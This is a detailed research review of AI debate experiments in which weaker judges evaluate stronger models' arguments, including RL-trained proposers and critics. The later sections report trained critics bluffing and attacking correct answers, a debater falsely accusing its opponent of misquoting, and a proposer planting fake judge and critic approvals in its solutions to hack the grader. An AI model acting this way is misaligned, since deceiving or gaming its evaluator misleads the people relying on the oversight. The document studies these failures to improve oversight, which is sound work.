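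### When a judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues did not select among arguments. They prompted a model to write a solution and a critic to agree or disagree with it, then measured how well a weaker judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge could see the whole problem. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores on correct and incorrect answers.

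| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

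Debate succeeded in the three pairings where the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was on its own. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good, so the critic had little to add. Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one can't explain why only three pairings succeeded, because the debater was better at checking answers than at solving the problems in all five.

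The judges also treated the critic differently. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict, to see whether it had checked the answer, for example by working through a case, or had only summarised what the debaters said. In the successful pairings, judges with a critic checked in at least 91% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, so the critic seems to have made it less likely to check. The study covered only five pairings, and both conditions held in the three successes and failed in the other two, so it can't show which condition matters more.

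The effect of the critic's opening statement depended on the judge's existing bias. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted solutions too readily, and the opening statement cut its acceptance of wrong ones by 35 points. Opus 4.5 was too sceptical, and the opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 points. A critic that could only attack solutions would have been little use to Opus 4.5, which mostly needed confirmation that a solution was right.

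The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge. The judge's score in debates barely changed, but its score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The gain also fell, to 7.3 points, when the prompt no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. Adding a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit as adding a critic, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

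Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A rebuttal did help in Arcadia Alignment's work on programming, but the critic there had to attack every solution, including correct ones, so the proposer had false objections to answer. A critic that can agree raises fewer false objections, so a rebuttal has less to correct. The two studies also measured different things, since Elasky and colleagues counted correct verdicts and Arcadia Alignment counted correct solutions.

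In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect gained access to a better classifier's judgments, which is useful information. But that information is only as reliable as the critic is honest, and the experiment didn't reward the critic for winning. A reader commenting on a forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, objected that the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and not like adversarial debate. The format's developers agreed that it wasn't adversarial, and said they wanted to test both competitive and partly cooperative versions under optimisation. The experiment therefore shows when a judge can use a well-informed critic, but it didn't test whether a judge could still use one selected for winning.

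### Planning to win over an audience

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces TreeDebater, a system for formal debates in which two sides argue about a motion. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. Like Arcadia Alignment's method, TreeDebater looks ahead through a tree of replies, but its tree contains arguments about a motion that has no agreed answer.

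Before the debate, TreeDebater proposes several main claims and writes out likely attacks on each, replies to those attacks, and so on. Scoring models then rate how strongly each argument supports its own side or damages the argument it answers. The strength of an argument x, looking k replies ahead, is

f_k(x) = f₀(x) − γ · max f_{k−1}(y)

where f₀(x) is the argument's own rating, y ranges over the possible replies, and γ reduces the weight of replies that the opponent may never make. Suppose γ is 0.5. A claim rated 0.9 whose best reply is rated 0.8 has a strength of 0.5. A claim rated 0.7 whose best reply is rated only 0.2 has a strength of 0.6, so the system prefers the less impressive claim that is harder to attack.

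During the debate, TreeDebater keeps a second tree that records which claims each side has made and which of them are under attack. It uses this tree to decide whether to make a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack, or answer an attack. A language model playing the audience then comments on the draft speech, including its clarity, use of evidence and persuasiveness, based partly on records of human debates. TreeDebater revises the speech in response, then adjusts it to fit the time limit.

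Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system in which several models cooperate to write the speeches. When people heard two versions of the same speech, TreeDebater's average persuasiveness score was 3.69 against 3.54 with the systems running on Gemini-2.0-flash, and 4.01 against 3.47 on DeepSeek-V3. In full debates with Gemini, TreeDebater won the larger share of opinion changes 46% of the time, and Agent4Debate did 13% of the time. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%.

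These gains are in winning debates, since every measure records how the audience reacted. Wang and colleagues say such debates have no ground-truth answer, so they couldn't count correct verdicts. They could have tested whether listeners could explain the other side's best argument afterward, or checked whether the evidence in the speeches was accurate. Some listeners praised TreeDebater's evidence and examples. Others found speeches "too mean" or too focused on picking apart details. Wang and colleagues attribute these complaints to the simulated audience's preference for a more emotional, human-sounding style.

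Planning around the strongest reply could still make speeches more informative, because a claim that survives a good objection is more likely to be sound than an untested one. But if the scoring models rate a misleading reply as highly effective, TreeDebater will prepare that reply and avoid true claims that are vulnerable to it. Like the judge's score in best-of-N, the formula includes the expected effect on the debate but not accuracy.

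The comparison was also small. The full debates covered four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek, and three people rated each debate. Agent4Debate often ran over time, so the experimenters cut off the ends of its speeches, which may account for some of TreeDebater's advantage. When both systems used DeepSeek, the same side won on four of the seven motions whichever system argued for it. Wang and colleagues concluded that listeners were relying more on their own beliefs about the motion than on how well anyone debated.

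## Self-play training in which each debater is assigned an answer

Unlike best-of-N, self-play training changes a debater's weights. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. In it, Arnesen, Rein and Michael of New York University used the same kind of hidden-story questions as Khan and colleagues.

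As in that study, only the debaters could read the story, and a program checked their quotations for the judge. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge read all four speeches, picked a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

### Preparing the judge

The researchers planned to use the judge's confidence as the reward, so it had to be reliable. Their starting model, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. They therefore fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier studies to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, so the model learned to match human judgments rather than correct answers.

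Preliminary experiments by the same team suggest why this mattered. When the dishonest debater restated the question and its answer at the start and end of its speech, an untuned judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning the judge stopped the trick from working. A debater trained against the untuned judge might well have learned to use it.

### From verdicts to new weights

The debater was a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, most of them written by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by people. Then it practised against itself:

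1. The researchers pick a question and choose one side as the target.
2. The model writes one opening speech for the other side and two alternative openings for the target.
3. The debate continues separately from each opening, and the target again writes two alternative speeches. This gives four complete debates.
4. The judge reports its confidence in the target's answer at the end of each debate. A second speech is scored by the debate it appears in, and an opening by the average of its two debates.

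Each run of these steps yields three pairs of competing speeches. Running them for both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs in one round of practice, and the researchers ran two rounds.

They trained on the pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better output in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech beat the other. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. For speeches y₀ and y₁ with scores r₀ and r₁, the target preference is

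P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference in score counts. The model's own preference is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))])

Here x is the prompt, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, which is the model as it stood after imitation. The constant β, set to 0.5, limits how far training pulls the two models apart. Training then minimises

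L = H(P, P_θ) − α · π_θ(y_w)

H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The last term gives a small extra push, with α = 0.005, toward the better speech y_w. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, but a plus would make the better speech less likely, contrary to the stated purpose.)

Suppose one opening leaves the judge 70% confident in the target's answer and the other leaves the judge 50% confident. The target preference P is then 80%. To match it, the model must raise the odds of writing the better speech over the worse one to about 16 times their value in the reference model. If the judge's confidence were 52% and 50% instead, P would be 53.5% and the odds would need to rise by only about a third. Standard DPO would treat both pairs alike, and much of what the model learned from the second would be noise.

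These formulas don't include the correct answer. The model also practises both sides of every question, so half of its training consists of making a wrong answer convincing. Researchers hope the skills it learns will help the right side more than the wrong side.

### A large change in winning and a small one in accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested versions of the model saved at different points in training on 433 new questions. The starting model won 31% of its debates against the other versions, and the fully trained model won 67%. In debates between the two, the trained model won 82.5%.

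To measure judge accuracy, they had each version debate a copy of itself. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model than with the starting model. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a result (they report p < 10⁻⁶). They call the link between winning and usefulness "small but significant". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also describes the improvement as modest.

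A gain of four points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts. Even if all 17 had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, a simple before-and-after test would give a p-value above 10⁻⁵. The published p-value must therefore be based on more than one verdict per question from each model, and extra debates about the same questions provide little evidence of how the result would carry over to new ones. The paper gives no numerical interval for the gain. Treating the two models' results as independent samples of 433 questions would give a range of roughly −2 to +10 points. Using the same questions for both models should narrow that range, though by an unknown amount.

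The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with the untrained consultant 36% of the time and with the trained one about half the time, but was no more accurate with the trained one.

### Why consultancy did worse

Arnesen and colleagues suggest three reasons: the judge hears only one side, it cannot compare the arguments directly, and training without an opponent rewards exploiting the judge. To tell these reasons apart, they added two stronger forms of consultancy, which use the same consultants and change only what the judge does with their speeches.

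In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge scores them separately, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the right answer after hearing its consultant, and 60% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the other one. In ordinary consultancy, the judge hears only one of them, and is wrong whenever that consultant argues for the wrong answer. Ensembling gives the right answer the average of 80% and 40%, which is 60%, so in this example the judge is always right. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

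The table shows judge accuracy across all stages of training. A question counts as harder if the starting debater chose the wrong answer when allowed to pick a side, as it did 34% of the time.

| | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

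Showing the judge both sides added four points, and showing them together added three more. So seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate came from how the judge received the arguments, with no change in how the models were trained.

In principle, a judge could have partly made up for this by reasoning about the consultant's motives, like the judge who learned from a debater's pass in the 11-fact example. The prompt even told the judge to decide against a consultant whose case seemed weaker than a case for the right answer should be. With 68% accuracy, the judge apparently did this only imperfectly.

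The last two points could come from rebuttal or from the different training. Rebuttal seems unlikely, because the judge was just as accurate when debates ended after the opening speeches, before anyone could reply. These one-turn debates are also the best test of the exploitation explanation, because debate and double consultancy then look identical to the judge and only the training differs. The judge was equally accurate with both at first, but by the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant. However, the difference was not statistically significant for the final consultant, which is the most important comparison for predicting the effect of longer training. The team's preliminary one-turn experiments, with different models, found no detectable difference between debate and double consultancy.

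So debate training depends most on the explanation with the least support. The experiment also provides little evidence that debate works because lies are easy to refute. The judge benefited mostly from seeing the best evidence for each answer.

### What the debaters learned to say

The trained debater quoted 96% more words than the starting model. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely statistically significant because the amounts varied so much. Almost all (98%) of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

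The researchers then gave the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to persuade the original judge in particular, while the debaters had learned skills that also work on other judges. However, both judges are OpenAI models, so this test would not detect a trick that exploits a weakness they share.

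In the published transcripts, the trained debaters use better evidence but behave worse. One question is how many times Mrs. Perkins, a passenger on a spaceship, runs into an actress called Darling. The starting model argued for "twice", but supported the second meeting with an irrelevant line of dialogue. The trained model quoted the sentence in which Darling and a companion sit down across from Mrs. Perkins. Its trained opponent then quoted the same sentence and claimed it described a meeting between Darling and the companion. A careful judge could see from the quotation that this was false.

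In the other story, a man is about to propose to his girlfriend, and the debaters disagree about whether he wants a temporary arrangement or a permanent marriage. The trained debater on the "temporary" side quoted his rehearsed proposal at length, whereas the starting model had quoted only its last sentence. But in its opening speech the trained debater also claimed twice that its opponent's quotation was "not found in the text", although the opponent hadn't spoken yet and the program had marked the sentences in question as genuine. In its second speech, it accused the opponent of misquoting a line and then quoted the same line. The opponent filled out its case with a passage about the man kicking an elevator door.

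The model had apparently learned that accusing an opponent of inventing quotations is a good move, without learning to check whether the accusation was true. In this game, the judge could use the program's marks to dismiss the accusation. Two questions are too few to show how common such accusations were, but they show that a count of quoted words includes material that gives the judge no information.

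### Anthropic's earlier attempt

Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried something similar at Anthropic and published a progress update in 2023. He used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2 on 1,586 two-choice questions about the same collection of stories. Each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other over several rounds.

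A debater's reward was the judge's logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This rewards certainty more than the NYU scheme does, because raising the judge's confidence from 98% to 99% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 67%. The NYU researchers also tried a logit-based reward, and that model won 42% of its debates against the one trained directly on the judge's confidence.

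Radhakrishnan also trained the judge alongside the debaters, by showing it the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to read debates better.

This gain is about the same size as the one at NYU, but it has a different cause. The debaters improved at NYU while the judge stayed fixed, whereas at Anthropic the judge improved and the accuracy figures average over debaters of every strength. When Radhakrishnan compared weak debaters with strong ones, he found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy, probably, he thought, because the models' abilities were limited. He also found that accuracy fell considerably when one debater was much stronger than the other. Self-play hides this problem by keeping the sides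 equal.

His debaters did become more convincing. They quoted roughly the same amount throughout training, but after reading about 30 debates without knowing which model had produced them, he thought later versions picked better evidence. If he was right, debaters can learn to supply better evidence without the judge becoming measurably more accurate.

### How far the result reaches

The NYU judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story. Debate is meant for cases where the debaters reason better than the judge and may find tricks it can't detect. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that giving only the debaters access to a text may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability, and that stronger models might learn to win with obfuscated arguments.

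The judge may have become slightly more accurate simply by seeing more of the hidden story, since the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of it. Khan and colleagues' result has the same possible explanation. A useful control would give the judge the same number of quoted words, chosen by a simple method such as the word matching that Perez and colleagues used.

Both training studies used questions from one collection and models from 2023 and 2024, and neither tested the trained debaters on people. Fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts makes it more like a human judge, but people might still react differently to new arguments. Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people in a setting where it did little for most model judges, so results from one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

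Assigning sides also gives a debater no incentive to learn which answer is right, because it must defend whichever one it receives. Later training runs, including those by Kenton and colleagues, instead used debates about a model's own answer.

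## Reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic

When a model argues for its own answer, it can learn from the judge's verdicts which answers to give as well as how to defend them. Two teams trained models this way in 2026 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Both teams found that debate produced more accurate answers than a single-player baseline. In one project, the judge also came to reject more and more correct answers.

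### What the critic earns

In Kenton and colleagues' training loop, one model writes both the solution and the critique. The proposer receives r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Both rewards update the same weights.

The critic therefore gains from any rejection, including a mistaken one, and confirming that an answer is correct can only lower its reward. Suppose the judge would accept a correct answer 90% of the time without an objection, but only 70% of the time after a false one. Raising the false objection triples the critic's average reward, from 0.1 to 0.3.

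The critic's incentives also get worse as the proposer gets better. As an invented example, suppose a critic could learn two skills. Finding real errors lowers the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 40 percentage points and doesn't affect acceptance of correct ones. Sounding certain that something is wrong lowers acceptance of every answer by 15 points.

| Proposals that are correct | Average gain from finding real errors | Average gain from sounding certain |
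|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 15 points |
| 95% | 2 points | 15 points |

A critic can learn both skills, but bluster earns more reward once more than 62.5% of the proposals are correct. If debate training makes the proposer accurate, the critic spends most of its practice arguing against correct answers.

### Better answers before a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on the harder questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. The two-turn version of the debate ended with the critique. The four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

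For comparison, they trained a single-player baseline and a model rewarded for matching the known correct answers, expecting these to mark a floor and a ceiling. Proposal accuracy rose in every run, and with the Llama judge both versions of debate ended up between these two runs. When a copy of Qwen judged instead, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

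The judge's verdicts got worse over the same period. In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The Qwen judge changed in the same direction, but more gradually. Transcripts showed that accuracy fell because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or inadequate regardless of its content. In the four-turn debates, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

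These curves come from a single random seed. The team also spent more effort refining the prompts for debate than for the baseline, and did not run a version with an untrained critic. The order of the curves is therefore weak evidence that debate beats the baseline. The evidence that the critic learned to bluff is stronger, because the transcripts show it bluffing with both judges and this behaviour follows directly from the payoff.

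The way Wells and colleagues calculated rewards helps explain how the proposer could keep improving. For each question, they collected eight attempts from the proposer and subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. An attempt therefore becomes more likely only if it scores above the average for that question. If harsh critiques lower the judge's acceptance of all eight attempts by 30 points, the average also falls by 30 points, and the proposer learns the same thing it would have learned without them.

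This protection fails if the critic gets every solution rejected, because all eight rewards are then the same and the proposer learns nothing. It also fails if critiques hurt correct solutions more than wrong ones, because the proposer then learns to favor wrong solutions. That could happen if correct solutions are longer or less familiar and so give the critic more to criticize.

### Accuracy that lasts

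Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to debate, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both debaters could reason privately before writing to the judge, which didn't see that reasoning.

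The critic also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The table gives each method's peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak proposal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and compared them with three baseline runs and one run trained on correct answers. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but warn that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, although most of the variation comes from how hard the problem is.

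The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more than the two-point gain. In the baseline, accuracy fell after the peak even as the judge kept giving higher rewards, whereas with a critic it levelled off near its peak. The researchers could find the peak only because they knew the answers. A developer using debate on questions without known answers would see the reward rising and could not tell when to stop, so accuracy has to stay high wherever training ends.

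To see whether the judge was still doing its job, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. The table shows three invented judges, each reading 75 correct answers and 25 wrong ones.

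| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fooled by either side | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Fooled by the critic | 15 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 39% | 0.19 |

The second judge accepts nearly every answer, but its accuracy drops only from 85% to 77% because most of the answers are correct. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when the critic has fooled the judge, so it can detect hacking by either player.

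The MCC is above zero exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, so the proposer still gets more reward on average for correct answers. In the table, this gap is 16 points for the judge fooled by the critic and only 11 for the judge fooled by the proposer, although the second judge is right about twice as often.

The MCC fell steadily during training in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Some of this difference could come from slower learning. To keep the two-player runs stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A single-player run slowed by the same amount would show how much slower learning contributed.

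One test suggests that the debaters had mostly stopped improving rather than just learning slowly. The researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of its opponent. Early on, later proposers did better against the same critic, and later critics did better against the same proposer. After about 40% of training, neither pattern was consistent, and accuracy had levelled off at about the same point. It is still unclear whether hacking would appear in a longer run.

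### How the baseline fooled its judge

The baseline proposer learned to include fake comments from the judge or the critic in its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's evaluations became more superficial, and their average length fell from 3,000 words to 500.

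In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 must come first and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The proposer ended its solution with invented approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge repeated the proposer's steps and accepted them.

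Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a similar failure when a model trains on its own verdicts without reference answers. Kenton and colleagues also found evidence that such tricks spread easily from one question to another. When they repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while the model that learned from a judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap in reward. They suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to a problem, while a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every problem. If so, a model could learn to hack the judge on a few questions and then do it everywhere, an effect that best-of-N selection cannot reveal.

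They tried two ways of fixing the baseline without adding a critic. They had the judge compare two solutions instead of grading one, but the model learned to hack this judge even faster. They also made the proposer write short, numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell quickly.

### What the critic learned

With the full-strength judge and a word limit, the critic often made useful points. In one example, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and answered about 15.86. The critic objected that the expression can never equal this value, because the underlying equation would then have only one real solution instead of the three it needs. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The true minimum is about 15.97, so a short critique had exposed an error of less than 1%.

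In another example, the solution was correct, but the critic made up a contradiction in the solution's handling of a special case. The judge checked that case, found that the solution handled it correctly, and ruled for the proposer. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different outcomes, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurs. In their wider review, the researchers found that the critic's nitpicking sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

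The results depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The judge seemed to treat length as a sign of quality. Kenton and colleagues say in their post about the work that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Subtracting the group average cannot help then, because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives correct and wrong answers nearly the same reward.

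With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also acknowledge that the limit may keep a correct critic from making its case when an error takes more than 150 words to explain. This problem may be less visible in competition mathematics, where pointing out one wrong step is often enough to refute a solution. A flaw in the design of a large experiment could take much longer to describe.

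### Weaker judges and deceptive prompts

To test whether a weaker judge would need more help from the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the full-strength judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the full-strength judge, the extra turn had shown no benefit.

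The proposer's reply helped, even though the critic kept bluffing and the proposer answered with capital letters, bold type and accusations. Having both sides seems to have returned the judge's attention to the mathematics. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit, perhaps because their critics hadn't been through training that rewards bluffing.

One experiment with the weakened judge gave both players deceptive instructions, telling the proposer to answer wrongly and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The proposer stopped following its instruction, as it had when only its own prompt was deceptive. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing it, so its verdicts were worse than with ordinary prompts, even though the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

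The reward corrected the proposer but did not stop the critic from lying, because only the proposer received more reward for being right. This difference also explains why the critic stopped conceding, even when its prompt listed truth as its primary duty.

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the critic could do better if its reward depended on the known correct answers. They kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic in two ways. In the first, they rewarded the critic for accurately classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, and it improved only slowly.

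The first result shows that the model could often tell whether a solution was correct, so the slow progress in the second suggests that the hard part was convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely have changed its first impression. If so, changing only the critic's incentives may not make the judge much better informed.

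Their scoring rule adds to the problem. The judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, and a proposer can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. A critic that truthfully points out the faulty step may then lead the judge to the wrong verdict. To avoid this, the judge would have to work out the answer on its own, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why the two studies disagree

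The studies differed in several ways that could explain why one judge held up and the other did not.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The starting model could already solve most problems | The starting model solved just under two-thirds |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Maximum length of a critique | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words | 50 to 150 words |
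| Proposal accuracy | Rose above the baseline's | Rose above the baseline's and stayed there |
| Judge's verdicts | Rejected more and more correct answers | Stayed reliable for much longer than in the baseline |

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems, saying the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues capped the length of the model's reasoning, which made the model artificially weak. The critic's reward supports part of this explanation, because when nearly every solution is correct, a critic has few real errors to find and earns most of its reward by attacking correct work.

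Wells and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the rules of the game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge to reject a solution, gets no extra reward for honesty and speaks last. They expected similar behaviour with other models and tasks. The preliminary runs at Google DeepMind support their view, because critics without a word limit dominated the game there too, even though the problems were hard enough that there were many real errors to find.

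So the easy problems cannot be the whole explanation. In both accounts, the payoff rewards bluffing, and the difference in results may depend largely on how much opportunity the critic had to bluff and how well the judge resisted. Running the MATH experiment with a 100-word limit would test this.

### When the critic's honesty matters

In both studies, the proposer's answers could improve while the critic's statements became less trustworthy. Whether that is a failure depends on what the developer wants from the debate. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer when they deploy the model, so they accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. The proposer then has to write solutions that hold up against the critic's arguments.

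They acknowledge a weakness in the lawyer comparison. Their critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also made many silly attempts to sway the judge, such as insisting in capital letters that a flaw was catastrophic. A proposer that prepares for such attacks may learn to write solutions that withstand them without making the solutions easier to check. The critic's statements would also be a poor guide for someone reading the debate to decide whether to trust an answer.

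Another concern with sharing one set of weights is that a model that learns to bluff as a critic could also bluff when it later answers users' questions. Kenton and colleagues want debate to prevent models from learning that cheating is rewarded, because that lesson could affect their other behaviour. They leave the link between debate training and broader tendencies such as deception to future work. Separate weights would keep the roles apart but would take twice the memory.

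### Changing what the critic earns

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Whether this works depends on how reliably the judge can recognise spurious critiques. Suppose the critic gets a reward of 0.2 for a spurious critique and 0.5 for a real one. If the judge recognises 40% of spurious critiques, the penalty must be larger than 0.5 (0.2/0.4) to deter them. If the judge also mistakes 20% of real critiques for spurious ones, the penalty must be smaller than 2.5 (0.5/0.2), or the critic will stop raising real ones.

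Suppose a weaker judge recognises only 10% of the false objections and wrongly penalises 30% of the real ones. The penalty would have to be above 2 and below 1.7, so no penalty would work, even though weaker judges are the ones that most need this repair. If the reward the critic loses goes to the proposer, the proposer also gains by calling every critique spurious.

Their other suggestion is for both players to write their closing statements at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its statement to the proposer's. But the critic could still save its attack for the closing statement, and the proposer would have to answer an objection it hadn't seen. The rules would therefore also have to forbid new objections at that stage, and the judge would have to enforce this. Giving the proposer the last word worked with DeepMind's weakened judge, though it gives the proposer, instead of the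 critic, the advantage of speaking last.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, but this may not be enough once training rewards the critic for winning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates that could end in a draw did no better than the baseline.

*RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) makes a larger change by rewarding the critic only for flaws that an outside check confirms. The critic names one specific problem, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and a validator tests the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic receives 1 and the writer of the answer receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so a false accusation gets no reward, however convincing it sounds.

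An answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so if the critic finds that requirement, the validator doesn't need to check the rest. *RLAC* reports that after training with a critic, 88.9% of the factual claims in eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B were correct, up from 65.3% before training. Training in which a validator checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a reward model's overall score for each answer reached 72.3%.

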